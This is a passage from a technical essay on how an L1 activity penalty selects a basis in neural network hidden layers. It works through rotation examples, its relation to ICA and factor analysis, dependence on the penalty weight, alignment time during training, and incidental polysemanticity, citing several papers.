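When one feature is active, rotating through θ again multiplies the L1 norm by cos θ + sin θ. When both are active, the activation vector is one of the four corners (±1, ±1). At 45 degrees, (1, 1) becomes (1.414, 0) up to sign, so a single neuron carries the whole signal and the L1 norm falls from 2 to 1.414. Averaged over all inputs, the cost at 45 degrees is

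1.414p(2 − p).

This is below 2p whenever p exceeds 2 − √2, or about 0.586. The L1 penalty is then lowest in the wrong basis, where one neuron computes the sum of the two features and the other computes their difference.

For a rotation angle θ between 0 and 45 degrees, the L1 penalty is 2p(cos θ + (1 − p) sin θ). It rises until tan θ = 1 − p and then falls, so for p between 0 and 1, the aligned basis and the 45-degree basis are both local minima.

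| p | Aligned cost | Cost at 45° | Angle of the ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 38.7° |
| 0.586 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 22.5° |
| 0.8 | 1.60 | 1.36 | 11.3° |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0° |

With p = 0.8, the L1 penalty decreases toward the aligned basis from any starting point within about 11 degrees of it, even though the other basis has a lower penalty. At p = 1, the penalty's peak has moved to the aligned basis, which then has the highest penalty of any orientation. So a researcher who finds that small rotations away from the aligned basis raise the penalty must also check larger rotations before concluding that L1 selects it.

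### The link to independent component analysis

Independent component analysis recovers independent source signals from recordings that mix them, and Wu and Yu call it closely related to dictionary learning. It works because mixtures of independent signals look more Gaussian than the signals themselves. Both it and L1 fail when all the sources are Gaussian, because independent Gaussian variables with equal variances remain independent under every rotation.

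For features that are not Gaussian, the direction of the difference matters to L1. The table compares pairs of independent features, all scaled to variance 1, before and after a 45-degree rotation. (A Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and long tails.)

| Distribution of each feature | Average absolute activation, aligned | At 45° | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Gaussian, p = 0.2 | 0.357 | 0.475 | aligned |
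| Laplace | 0.707 | 0.750 | aligned |
| Gaussian | 0.798 | 0.798 | tie |
| Uniform | 0.866 | 0.816 | 45° |
| Always 1 or −1 | 1 | 0.707 | 45° |

Sparse and Laplace features have a lower average absolute value than a Gaussian with the same variance, and mixing them raises it toward the Gaussian value of 0.798. Uniform and constant-size features have a higher average, so mixing them lowers the L1 penalty. A mixture of only two features can fall below the Gaussian value, as the 0.707 in the last row shows. For features that take the values 0 and ±1 and are nonzero with probability p, the aligned average at variance 1 is √p, which is below 0.798 for p up to 0.637. But the sum and difference of two such features already have a lower L1 penalty than the aligned basis once p exceeds 0.586, so comparing a feature with a Gaussian is only a rough guide to which basis L1 selects.

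Independence alone therefore does not make L1 find the right features. Expecting one neuron per feature is justified only if the features are known to be often near zero and occasionally large. L1 also uses differences in variance, which is how it could select the principal axes of the Gaussian data with variances 4 and 1. Independent component analysis usually removes these differences beforehand by rescaling the data.

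### Features that occur together

The same choice of basis arises in factor analysis, a statistical method common in psychology. It explains many observed variables, such as answers to a personality questionnaire, by a few hidden factors. A table of loadings shows how strongly each variable depends on each factor, and rotating the factors changes the loadings without changing the fit. One way to choose a rotation is to minimize the sum of the absolute values of the loadings. If we treat each row of the table as the activation vector for one input, and each factor as a neuron, this sum is the L1 activity penalty.

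Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022), in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using Lᵖ Losses and Related Inference Problems*, study this method with factors that may be correlated, which in our terms means that the decoder columns have length 1 but can be at any angle. They prove, under some conditions, that an L1-penalized fit approaches this method's solution as the penalty weight goes to zero. Their main guarantee concerns loadings with at most one nonzero entry per row, so that every input activates at most one neuron. If each neuron is active on some input, these loadings have the lowest L1 penalty, and only their signed permutations have an equally low penalty.

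For L1, this follows from the length bound we used to fix the scale. An output reaches that bound only if it lies along the columns in use, as every output does in the original basis. The argument doesn't depend on how the activations are distributed, so it also applies to features of constant size, as long as they never occur together.

*Sparse estimation via non-concave penalized likelihood in factor analysis model* (Hirose and Yamamoto, 2012) gives an example with six variables, three with loadings (0.6, 0.6) and three with loadings (0.6, −0.6). The absolute loadings sum to 7.2. A 45-degree rotation leaves each variable with a single nonzero loading of about 0.85, which reduces the sum to 5.1.

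Their next example shows the effect of noise. They simulated 50 observations from a model with six zero loadings, estimated the loadings and rotated them by the L1 criterion. Five of the six loadings that should have been zero came out between 0.07 and 0.12, and the sixth was exactly zero. We should expect this from a rotation in a plane, because it has only one angle to adjust. Once noise has moved the vectors off the axes, the rotation can generally return only one of them exactly to an axis. The orientation can therefore be nearly right even when almost none of the expected zeros are exact.

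When several neurons are active together, L1 can miss the true basis even without noise. Liu and colleagues construct an example with two factors and seven variables, which we can read as seven inputs with these activation vectors:

- one neuron active: (1.20, 0), (0.15, 0), (0, 0.27) and (0, 1.04)
- both neurons active: (0.25, 0.15), (1.05, 1.29) and (0.18, 0.11)

The absolute values add up to 5.690. Tilting the second decoder column toward the first by a small angle α changes the first activation from h₁ to h₁ − h₂ tan α. This adds (0.27 + 1.04) tan α = 1.31 tan α to the L1 penalty on the two inputs where only the second neuron was active. It removes (0.15 + 1.29 + 0.11) tan α = 1.55 tan α on the three inputs where both were active, because both activations are positive there. The second neuron's activations grow slightly, by a factor of 1/cos α, which matters only at larger angles. At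 4.8 degrees the sum is 5.680, slightly lower than before.

The tilted solution loses the exact zeros. For example, the input (0, 1.04) now has a first activation of −0.09. The loss falls by only 0.2%, but that is enough to move the minimum. It falls because the two neurons are usually active with the same sign, so part of the first neuron's activity can move into the second decoder column. If the signs had been mixed, decreases on some inputs would have cancelled increases on others.

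L1 still selects the true basis if we allow only rotations. A rotation tilts both columns together, so any drop in one neuron's L1 penalty is largely offset by a rise in the other's. This gives a check for any two-neuron layer with an orthonormal decoder. For a small rotation, the leak into silent neurons is the average of |h₂| over all inputs, with |h₂| counted as zero unless h₁ = 0, plus the average of |h₁|, counted as zero unless h₂ = 0. The current basis is a local minimum if this leak is larger than the absolute difference between the averages of sign(h₁)h₂ and sign(h₂)h₁. In Liu and colleagues' example, using sums instead of averages, the leak is 1.31 + 1.35 = 2.66 and the difference is 1.55 − 1.48 = 0.07.

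If the leak is zero, as with dense Gaussian data, a zero difference only shows that the slope is zero. For the variances 4 and 1, the difference is zero both on the principal axes and at 45 degrees, but one is the minimum and the other the maximum. In wider layers, every pair of neurons must pass the check. Even that is not quite enough, because leaks from several neurons into one silent neuron can partly cancel.

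Liu and colleagues also try the sum of the square roots of the absolute loadings. Like the two-thirds power, the square root is infinitely steep at zero, but here it applies to each individual activation, and in their example the minimum is the true basis. But this criterion has many more local minima. L1 usually gave similar results in their simulations and on real data, so they recommend starting with L1 and checking the result with a lower power.

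### Inputs spread around a circle

When the inputs are spread uniformly around a circle, the L1 penalty is the same for every orientation of the axes, but with four evenly spaced inputs it is lowest when the axes pass through them. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that the penalty on the uniform circle is also constant for any number of evenly spaced neurons in their ReLU layer, and for other powers of the activations as well as for L1. Varying the inputs' lengths as well makes no difference, because length only multiplies the penalty by a constant.

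They also note that with larger numbers of evenly spaced inputs, the penalty favors a discrete set of orientations rather than a single one. We can calculate how strong this preference is in the two-neuron linear layer.

| Evenly spaced inputs | Lowest average cost | Highest average cost | Difference | Bases that tie for the lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.414 | 41% | 1 |
| 8 | 1.207 | 1.307 | 8.2% | 2 |
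| 12 | 1.244 | 1.288 | 3.5% | 3 |
| 16 | 1.257 | 1.281 | 2.0% | 4 |
| Uniform circle | 1.273 | 1.273 | 0% | all |

The last column counts bases that differ only by a signed permutation as one basis. With eight inputs, the axes can pass through the inputs at 0 and 90 degrees or through those at 45 and 135 degrees, and both choices give the same L1 penalty. L1 therefore rules out every orientation in between but does not select a single basis.

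Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth ask how little symmetry is enough to remove an objective's preference for aligned axes. In this example, no finite number of evenly spaced inputs removes it completely. But as the number of inputs grows, more bases tie for the lowest L1 penalty, and the relative difference between the lowest and highest penalties shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, 25 bases tie, and the highest penalty is only 0.05% above the lowest.

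## Calculating how the effect grows and fades with the penalty weight

We can describe an L1 penalty's preference for a basis by which basis has the lowest total loss, how much higher the loss is in other bases, or how strong another influence in training must be to move the layer off its best basis. Even a tiny penalty weight λ can determine which basis is best. As λ grows, the extra loss in the other bases rises, peaks and falls back to zero. The influence that the layer can withstand also rises and falls, but the layer stays exactly aligned under such an influence only if some neurons are silent on some inputs while other neurons are active.

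### Why any positive weight can select a basis

The penalty ranks equivalent solutions in the same order at every λ above zero, so it favors the same one however small λ is. When λ is very small, though, training may take a very long time to reach that solution.

A penalized network usually doesn't converge to one of these equivalent solutions, because the penalty also changes the function a little. Liu and colleagues show in their Proposition 3 that as the penalty weight goes to zero, the penalized solution approaches the rotation of the unpenalized solution with the lowest L1 norm. Their result is for factor analysis with correlated factors, so the decoder columns have length 1 but can be at any angle to each other.

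The proposition holds for a fixed data set and makes two assumptions about all sufficiently small weights:

- The only minimizers are one solution and its signed permutations, which makes 2ᴷ·K! of them for K factors.
- We can follow each of these minimizers as the weight changes, and it moves continuously and stays bounded.

Let E be the lowest possible task loss, and let P be the lowest L1 penalty among the networks that reach it. For a given λ, the best network has a total loss of at most E + λP. Its task loss is at least E, so its penalty is at most P. Its task loss can exceed E by at most λP, which vanishes as λ goes to zero. The limiting network therefore has task loss E and a penalty of at most P, so no other network with task loss E has a lower penalty.

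Each assumption excludes a case we have already seen. The first fails if the inputs lie uniformly on a circle, because there are then infinitely many minimizers. The second fails if nothing fixes the layer's scale, because the activations then shrink while the decoder grows without bound. With eight evenly spaced inputs, two bases tie and there are 16 minimizers instead of eight. The proposition doesn't cover this case, but by the argument above, any limit is still one of the two L1-best bases.

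Liu and colleagues also conclude that when there are many data points for each parameter, the best penalty weight is often close to zero. It then takes less computation to fit the model without a penalty and rotate it afterwards than to search for the right weight.

### How much worse the other bases are

To see what happens at larger penalty weights, we return to two independent sparse Gaussian features with p = 0.1, which the network must copy to its output. Its encoder is diag(a)Q and its decoder is Qᵀ, so it rotates the input, multiplies the activation of each neuron i by a gain aᵢ, and rotates the result back. If both gains are 1, the output is exact in every basis, but the penalty lowers the optimal gains.

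For one neuron, let m₁ be the mean absolute activation and m₂ the mean squared activation, both measured at gain 1. The neuron adds

(1 − a)²m₂ + λam₁

to the total cost. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best gain,

a = 1 − λm₁/(2m₂),

and the cost at that gain is λm₁ − λ²m₁²/(4m₂). Once λ reaches 2m₂/m₁, the best gain is zero. The neuron is then silent on every input, and its cost is m₂, the whole signal that it would have carried.

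In this example, m₂ is 0.1 in every basis. The mean absolute activation m₁ is 0.0798 in the aligned basis and 0.1095 at 45 degrees. Wu and Yu give a closed formula for the average L1 norm of such features in any basis, so we could repeat this calculation for other bases and wider layers. The losses in the table are for both neurons together.

| λ | Gain, aligned | Gain at 45° | Cost, aligned | Cost at 45° | Penalty gap |
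|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.0156 | 0.0213 | 0.0057 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.0718 | 0.0945 | 0.0227 |
| 1.06 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.1334 | 0.1648 | 0.0314 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.1677 | 0.1936 | 0.0259 |
| 1.83 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.1854 | 0.2000 | 0.0146 |
| 2.2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.1970 | 0.2000 | 0.0030 |
| 2.51 | 0 | 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2000 | 0 |

For small λ, the gap in loss between misaligned and aligned neurons is 0.0595λ, as we found when we compared equivalent solutions. As λ grows, shrinkage reduces the gap to 0.0595λ − 0.0282λ², because shrinking lowers the loss more for the misaligned neurons, which have the larger penalty. The gap peaks at λ = 1.06. At λ = 1.83 the misaligned neurons output zero and their loss stops rising, while the loss of the aligned neurons keeps rising. At λ = 2.51 every neuron outputs zero, so the network's output is zero whatever Q is, and no basis is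 better than another.

For each of these two decoders, no encoder does better than diag(a)Q, because the objective is convex in each encoder row and the symmetry of the data puts its minimum there. The gap is therefore between the best network for one decoder and the best network for the other.

The penalty shrinks all of a linear neuron's activations by the same fraction, because the neuron has to multiply them by the same gain. It can therefore set them to zero only on all inputs at once. When we could set each activation freely, the penalty subtracted λ/2 from it and set small ones to zero. Activation shrinkage also occurs in sparse autoencoders, where *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* lists it among the drawbacks of L1 penalties.

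### How the curve depends on the data

The aligned neurons stop activating at λ = 2.51 for every p, because m₁ and m₂ are both proportional to p. For mixed neurons, the threshold depends strongly on p. In a very wide layer where each neuron mixes all the features evenly, its activation is roughly Gaussian with variance p, so it stops activating at about 2.51√p. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, this threshold is 0.25, a tenth of the aligned one. The gap then peaks at about λ = 0.23, at 82% of the signal's total variance, compared with only 16% in the two-neuron example.

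For dense Gaussian data the gap follows a different curve. With variances 4 and 1, m₁²/m₂ is 2/π for every neuron in every basis, so shrinkage lowers the loss by the same amount in each basis. The gap between the aligned basis and the one at 45 degrees is therefore 0.13λ until the first neuron goes silent. This happens at λ = 2.51, to the neuron that carries the weaker feature in the aligned basis. Both neurons at 45 degrees stay active until λ = 3.96, so misaligned neurons don't always go silent first.

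A large λ can even change which basis is best. Earlier, we compared weight decay with unit-length columns on a layer whose activations are (1, 1) on 48% of inputs, (√2, 0) on 26% and (0, √2) on 26%. With an orthonormal decoder, the original basis has the lower total loss when λ is small, but the basis rotated by 45 degrees does when λ is above about 1.74. At that point the gains in the original basis have dropped to 26%, so this would hardly matter in a network that does its task well. Still, the ranking for equivalent solutions is only guaranteed when λ is small.

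L2 weight decay also removes signals at critical strengths, but rotating the hidden layer doesn't change those strengths. In our example, decay with weight β on both layers multiplies the output by 1 − β/0.1, so the output reaches zero at β = 0.1 in every rotated basis. Under an L1 penalty, rotating the same layer by 45 degrees moves the threshold from 2.51 to 1.83. Ladewig and colleagues study how L2 decay removes signals in linear networks of any depth. With one hidden layer, each direction fades out continuously as the decay gets stronger, whereas with more hidden layers the transitions are abrupt. The critical strengths depend on the data through the directions that the network has to learn.

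### How much opposing pressure the best basis withstands

Suppose some other part of the training objective prefers the basis at 45 degrees. We can model this by adding a smooth cost

η sin²(θ − 45°),

where θ is the rotation away from the aligned basis and η is the strength of the pressure. This cost is η/2 at the aligned basis and zero at 45 degrees. At the aligned basis it falls at a rate of η per radian.

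Near exact alignment, the L1 penalty rises by 2√(2/π)·p(1 − p)λ per radian, or 0.144λ for p = 0.1. Because the rise is linear, exact alignment remains a local minimum as long as η is below 0.144λ. With λ = 0.1, for example, the layer stays exactly aligned under a pressure η of up to about 0.014.

This threshold does not account for shrinkage. Smaller activations also leak less into the silent neurons, so we multiply the threshold by the gain of the aligned neurons. The corrected threshold is largest at λ = 1.25, where the gain is one half. Its value there is p(1 − p) = 0.09, the most the aligned basis can withstand at any penalty weight. The penalty gap peaks at a smaller λ, so a weight that maximizes one does not quite maximize the other.

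For small λ, the basis at 45 degrees has a lower total loss than the aligned basis once η exceeds 0.119λ, but the aligned basis remains a local minimum until η reaches 0.144λ. The 45-degree basis is a local minimum for any η above 0.102λ, and no angle between the two is ever a local minimum. If η increases slowly, the layer can therefore stay exactly aligned up to 0.144λ and then turn by the full 45 degrees. If η then decreases, the layer can stay at 45 degrees until η falls to 0.102λ. Between 0.102λ and 0.144λ, the basis we find in a trained layer may depend on where the layer started.

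With dense Gaussian features, whose neurons are almost never exactly silent, even a small pressure η rotates the layer away from the aligned basis under the same L1 penalty. For variances 4 and 1, the average penalty rises by only 0.6λθ² near that basis, so η moves the minimum by about 0.84η/λ radians. At η = 0.1λ, the dense layer turns by almost 5 degrees, while the sparse layer doesn't turn at all. A larger λ brings the dense layer closer to alignment, but no finite λ aligns it exactly.

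*Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ₁-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (Wang, Wu and Yu, 2019) gives a general definition of this kind of resistance. A basis is a sharp local minimum if every small change in the decoder columns raises the average L1 norm at least in proportion to the size of the change.

For perpendicular sparse Gaussian features, the paper's lower bound on the sharpness implies a rise of at least 0.072λ per radian in our example. The actual rate is 0.144λ. The bound is half that because it has to hold for every way of moving the columns, including changes that are not rotations.

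They also prove that if the true feature directions are a sharp local minimum, the only other bases that are sharp local minima are signed permutations of those directions. The theorem assumes unlimited data and features whose active values vary continuously. Features that are always 0 or ±1 violate the second assumption, which is why we could find corners for them both at the aligned basis and at 45 degrees.

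The basis that most resists rotation need not have the lowest L1 penalty. In an example by Wang and colleagues, each of two features is active with probability 0.67, and when both are active their values are nearly equal or nearly opposite. The true basis is a sharp local minimum of the average L1 norm, so small pressures don't rotate it, but by our calculation a 45-degree rotation lowers that norm by about 1.5%. In the rotated basis, one neuron is often close to zero while the other is active, but it is almost never exactly zero unless both are. The average L1 norm therefore has no corner at the rotated basis, and any slight pressure turns that basis a little.

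### Pressure on the decoder alone

So far the encoder and decoder have turned together. The result changes if the encoder can turn independently. Suppose λ = 0.1 and the decoder tilts by 1 degree. If the encoder turned with it, each feature would also activate the other neuron. The best encoder instead keeps one feature per neuron, at the expense of a small reconstruction error. This remains the best choice up to a tilt of about 2 degrees.

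The tilt then adds about 0.19θ² to the loss, which has no corner. A pressure of 0.01 on the decoder tilts it by about 1.5 degrees, but the activations stay exactly aligned. So in a layer with separate encoder and decoder weights, a slightly tilted decoder is weak evidence against alignment. We should look instead at which features activate which neurons.

### Why values of λ are hard to compare

All these thresholds assume an orthonormal decoder and a squared error summed over the outputs. Putting weight decay on the decoder instead changes how the gap depends on λ. We saw that the cost is then proportional to λ^(2/3)μ^(1/3), where μ is the weight of the decay. For our two sparse features, the gap at 45 degrees becomes

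0.165 · λ^(2/3) · μ^(1/3),

as long as the penalties are too weak to change the function much. To double this gap, we have to multiply λ by 2.83 instead of 2, or multiply μ by 8. The pressure that exact alignment withstands follows the same power law, with 0.42 in place of 0.165. Two runs with the same λ but different weight decay therefore privilege the aligned basis to different degrees.

The λ values in the table also depend on how the code computes the loss. Halving the squared error halves every λ in the table. If we average the error over 768 outputs instead of summing it, the same λ counts 768 times as much. Averaging the penalty over the neurons instead of summing it has the opposite effect. With a different task loss, such as the cross-entropy that language models use, λ has different units.

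The silence threshold 2m₂/m₁ also depends on the scale of the data. If all inputs and targets become ten times larger, the threshold grows tenfold.

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) shows how large such a shift can be. The paper trains sparse autoencoders on the changes that LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds small trainable matrices to a model, makes to its activations. The target was 20 to 50 active latents at a time. Before the data was normalized, λ = 0.1 left 2,957 active, and reaching about 14 took λ = 5 with a learning rate of 0.001. After normalization, λ = 0.12 left 53 active and λ = 0.15 left 31. The paper explains that without normalization the squared error outweighs the penalty, as we'd expect if the unnormalized activations were large. But even after normalization, λ doesn't determine the count precisely, since λ = 0.08 left 43 active, fewer than λ = 0.12.

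For a linear neuron, the fraction λm₁/(2m₂) is the share of the activation lost to shrinkage. It is easier to compare across runs than λ because it doesn't depend on the units. A run that shrinks its activations by 4% is near the start of the curve, and one that shrinks them by 40% is near the peak of the gap in our two-feature example.

### What happens in larger networks

Experiments that vary λ on the hidden activations of larger networks mostly count active neurons. They can test the predictions about silent neurons, but they don't measure the penalty gap because they never compare the trained layer with a rotated one. The number of silent neurons isn't a measure of the gap either, because in simulations by Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth the penalty silenced most neurons without favoring any orientation.

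The largest of these sweeps is by Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*. They wanted to make language models cheaper to run, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at eight penalty weights. Each of its feedforward blocks has 5,632 hidden neurons with a ReLU. An average of 911 were active on each token without a penalty, 29 at a weight of 0.00002, and fewer than one at 0.0001.

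These weights look much smaller than ours, but most of the difference comes from the units. Cetin and colleagues average the penalty over 28 layers and all the neurons in each. If we wrote the penalty as a sum, as we have so far, a weight of 0.00002 would become about 0.00000000013. Their loss is also a cross-entropy, and only the optimizer's weight decay discourages the model from shrinking its activations and enlarging its decoder weights.

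The model lost most of its activity before it lost much performance. At a penalty weight of 0.00002, cross-entropy rose from 2.255 to 2.297, and mean accuracy on seven tasks barely changed, from 46.4% to 46.2%. Cetin and colleagues report essentially no drop in task performance up to 0.00003, but their detailed results show an accuracy of 44.8% at that weight. Activity also became very uneven across tokens. At the largest weight, fewer than one neuron was active on average, but a few tokens still activated several hundred.

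As in our calculation, more neurons fell permanently silent as the penalty weight grew. At 0.00002, over 30% were inactive for a whole training step of about a million tokens. The best network at that penalty weight did not need to silence them, however. When the researchers kept resetting part of the silent neurons' incoming weights toward random values, almost none stayed silent, and the average number of active neurons was still 29, with a cross-entropy of 2.298 and an accuracy of 46.6%. A ReLU neuron whose input is always negative receives no gradient and stays off, whereas a silent neuron in a linear layer can become active again as soon as that lowers the loss.

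The timing of the penalty matters for the same reason. In another run, Cetin and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps without a penalty, then raised its weight to 0.0003 over the next 5,000 steps. This is fifteen times the weight that left 29 neurons active, yet the run ended with 108 active and almost none permanently silent. Our formula gives one best gain for each λ, so it can't produce this result. The sweep supports the general prediction that a stronger penalty silences more neurons when the training schedule stays the same, but we can't predict the state of a ReLU network from the final λ alone.

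Network depth also complicates the comparison. At the same nominal penalty weight, the average number of active neurons fell from 39 in an 8-layer model to 24 in a 38-layer one. Because the penalty is averaged over layers, the weight on each neuron was almost five times smaller in the deeper model, so we might have expected more active neurons. The deeper model also trained on four times as much text, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of the extra text.

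*Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (2026) shows that the same penalty schedule can have very different effects on two data sets. In networks trained on artificial images of simple shapes, λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1 over 50 epochs. By the end, 41.7% of the neurons were dead (permanently silent) on the dSprites data set and 90.6% on Shapes3D. The rate on Shapes3D was already about 90% at the start, when λ was lowest, so the later increase in λ can't explain most of the dead neurons there.

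The paper reports that L1 did as badly as a top-k mask or worse. The mask left 34.4% of neurons dead on dSprites. But the L1 networks were much sparser, with over 99% of activations at zero compared with 90% under the mask. A fair comparison would need to test both methods at the same sparsity.

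## Following the alignment during training

A training run can stop before it reaches the basis with the lowest total loss, or it can settle in a different basis. With a small L1 penalty, a linear layer first learns the task and then slowly rotates toward alignment. Training with a top-k mask has no such slow phase, but it can leave many neurons untrained.

### Why alignment takes a time proportional to 1/λ

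Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If w stands for all the weights, L for the task loss and P for the average L1 norm of the activations, the weights change at the rate

dw/dt = −∇L(w) − λ∇P(w).

When λ is small, the task loss dominates until the network fits the task. The weights are then close to a set of equivalent solutions. Moving away from this set raises the task loss, so the penalty can move the weights only a distance proportional to λ in that direction. Along the set, the task loss is constant, so only the penalty moves the weights, at a speed proportional to λ. Halving λ halves this speed but leaves the path almost the same, so alignment takes twice as long.

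We can work out the time for two sparse Gaussian features with p = 0.1 and an orthonormal decoder. Turning the layer by a small angle changes both the encoder and the decoder, and moves the weights by a distance of twice that angle. Gradient flow therefore turns the layer at a quarter of the penalty's slope:

dθ/dt = −0.036λ(cos θ − sin θ).

A layer that starts 30 degrees from alignment reaches it after 22.6/λ units of time. Starting from 44 degrees takes 76/λ, because the slope falls to zero at 45 degrees.

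Near a solution, errors in the output shrink a hundredfold in about 23 units of time, regardless of λ. With λ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01, the network needs about 2,300 steps to fit the task and 2.3 million to align from 30 degrees. Alignment lowers the total loss by only 0.00005, compared with 0.2 for the whole signal, so the loss curve looks flat long before the layer stops rotating.

The sparse layer reaches alignment in a finite time because the penalty's slope stays nonzero as the misalignment angle approaches zero. With dense Gaussian features of variances 4 and 1, the slope shrinks to zero with the angle, so a small misalignment falls by a factor of ten every 7.7/λ units of time but never reaches zero.

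### When the 1/λ rule holds

The derivation assumes that something fixes the layer's scale, that λ is small enough for the fit to be much faster than the drift, and that nothing else, such as the optimizer, moves the weights along the set of solutions. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) prove the two-phase behavior for L2 weight decay as its strength goes to zero. They assume that the task loss is smooth, that the unpenalized run stays bounded, and that the solutions near the end of that run form a smooth surface, with the loss curving upward in every direction that leaves it.

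The theorem doesn't cover the L1 penalty, which has corners. In our two-feature example, though, the average penalty has a corner only at alignment, so it is smooth during training before that point.

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, give a theorem for gradient descent with a broader class of penalties, including L1. If the task loss falls steeply enough around the starting point, and the step size and penalty weight are small enough, the network first fits the data. The penalty then approaches its lowest value among the solutions after a number of steps proportional to 1/(step size × penalty weight). The penalty cannot approach that value in every network, because a run can end in a false minimum such as the one at 45 degrees for features with values 0 and ±1. The theorem supports the time scale, but we still have to check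 which minimum the run reaches.

The delay often grows more slowly than 1/λ in practice. The available measurements concern grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and generalizes only much later. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), reducing weight decay from 1 to 0.1 made the delay six times as long, rather than ten. The paper attributes the difference to the size of the weights at the start of the slow phase, which also depends on the decay. At 0.01 or below, no run had generalized when training stopped after 15,000 steps. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted 297 runs and found a grokking time proportional to λ^−0.64, which means that a tenfold reduction in λ makes it only about 4.4 times as long. Neither experiment measured alignment with neurons, so the results only suggest that 1/λ is a rough guide when λ is not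 very small.

### How one neuron wins a feature

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) study a case where the L1 penalty aligns every feature with an axis but can still put two features on the same neuron. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. Their earlier forum report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes the model and the derivation in detail.

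The model has n input features and m ≥ n hidden neurons. Each training input sets exactly one feature to 1 and the rest to 0, and the network must reproduce that input. The encoder and decoder share their weights, which fixes the scale. The hidden layer is linear, with an L1 penalty on its activations. The output layer has a ReLU, and neither layer has biases.

Let wᵢ be the vector of m weights that connects feature i to the neurons. Since only one feature is on at a time, wᵢ is also the hidden activation vector for input i, so for these data the L1 activity penalty is the same as an L1 penalty on the weights. Output j for input i is ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ). The total cost is the sum over all features of

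(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁,

where the middle sum runs over the other features j. As in Elhage and colleagues' model, rotating all the wᵢ together leaves the task loss unchanged, so only the L1 term depends on the axes.

Gradient flow combines three forces on wᵢ. If we leave out a constant factor, as the report does, they are

dwᵢ/dt = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)wᵢ − Σ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)wⱼ − λ sign(wᵢ).

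- The first term, which the report calls feature benefit, stretches wᵢ toward length 1.
- The second term, interference, pushes wᵢ away from other features' vectors when they point in similar directions.
- The third term, regularization, shrinks every nonzero weight at the same rate.

Suppose first that there is no interference. Feature benefit increases each weight in proportion to its size, but the penalty subtracts the same amount from all of them. A weight therefore grows only if its absolute value is above

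λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²).

For wᵢ = (0.8, 0.6), the feature benefit and the penalty balance along the vector's length when 1 − ‖wᵢ‖² is about 1.4λ. The threshold is then 1/1.4, or 0.71, which lies between the two weights, so the first grows and the second shrinks. The sideways part of the L1 gradient, which we calculated for the activation vector (4, 3), causes this change. As the second weight shrinks, the threshold rises toward 1, and the weight reaches zero after about 1.25/λ units of time.

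With many neurons, the threshold rises past one weight after another until only the largest remains. If m′ neurons still have nonzero weights for the feature, a typical weight is about 1/√m′ and the L1 norm is about √m′. In the report's derivation, this norm falls roughly as 1/(λt), so the number of remaining neurons falls as 1/(λt)² and reaches one after a time proportional to 1/λ. With 100,000 neurons and λ = 0.00001, the values in the report's simulation, the formula gives about 100 remaining neurons at t = 10,000 and one at t = 100,000. Nearly all the weights therefore reach zero in the first tenth of that time.

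### Two features on one neuron

The neuron that ends up representing a feature is usually the one with the largest weight for it at the start of training. These initial weights are random, so the same neuron may have the largest weight for two features. Interference between the two features is weak at first and matters mainly once they share a neuron.

If both weights on that neuron have the same sign, each feature also activates the other's output, and this interference shrinks both weights until one or both reach zero. If the signs are opposite, the inner product wᵢ · wⱼ is negative and the output ReLU sets the unwanted output to zero. The features can then share the neuron without interfering, one with a weight near 1 and the other with a weight near −1.

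In a layer of m neurons, two given features have their largest weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m, and these weights have opposite signs half the time. Among the n(n − 1)/2 pairs that n features form, we therefore expect about n²/(4m) to share a neuron with opposite signs. For 256 features, that is 64 pairs in a layer of 256 neurons, 16 in a layer of 1,024 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. The expected number falls to one at 16,384 neurons.

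The researchers trained networks with 256 features and m hidden neurons, with m between 256 and 4,096. The count fell in proportion to 1/m, and the constant 1/4 was fairly accurate. At the end of training, every weight was either zero or close to 1 or −1, so each feature lay along an axis. Their theory of how a single feature becomes sparse leaves out interference, and they say they can't yet make confident theoretical claims about all three forces together.

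Alignment with the axes therefore doesn't guarantee one feature per neuron, even though training has found the minimum here. Each feature adds the least possible loss when its vector lies on an axis and causes no interference, so a network with shared neurons has the same total loss as one without. The two networks are not rotations of each other, since a rotation can't turn opposite directions into perpendicular ones. When an input switches on both features that share a neuron, the neuron receives 1 − 1 = 0 and the network outputs neither feature, while a network with separate neurons reproduces both. The training data contain no such inputs, so this difference doesn't affect the loss.

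### The objection about features that occur together

A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends heavily on features never occurring together. The commenter expected far fewer shared neurons, perhaps none after long enough training, if each feature were on independently with some reasonable probability. One of the researchers agreed that the result depends on this assumption but thought it was fairly realistic, since most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. He expected the winner-take-all effect to dominate in most cases, and agreed that someone should test it.

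If the two features sometimes occurred together, giving each its own neuron would be better, but longer training alone might not separate them. Because the encoder and decoder share their weights, a small weight ε on an unused neuron changes the output only in proportion to ε². It can therefore lower the task loss by at most order ε², while it raises the L1 penalty in proportion to λε. For small enough ε, the penalty outweighs the gain and the weight returns to zero. Once two features share a neuron and their other weights have vanished, gradient descent can't move one of them to an unused neuron by small steps. Co-occurrence would have to separate the features earlier, while each still has weights on several neurons.

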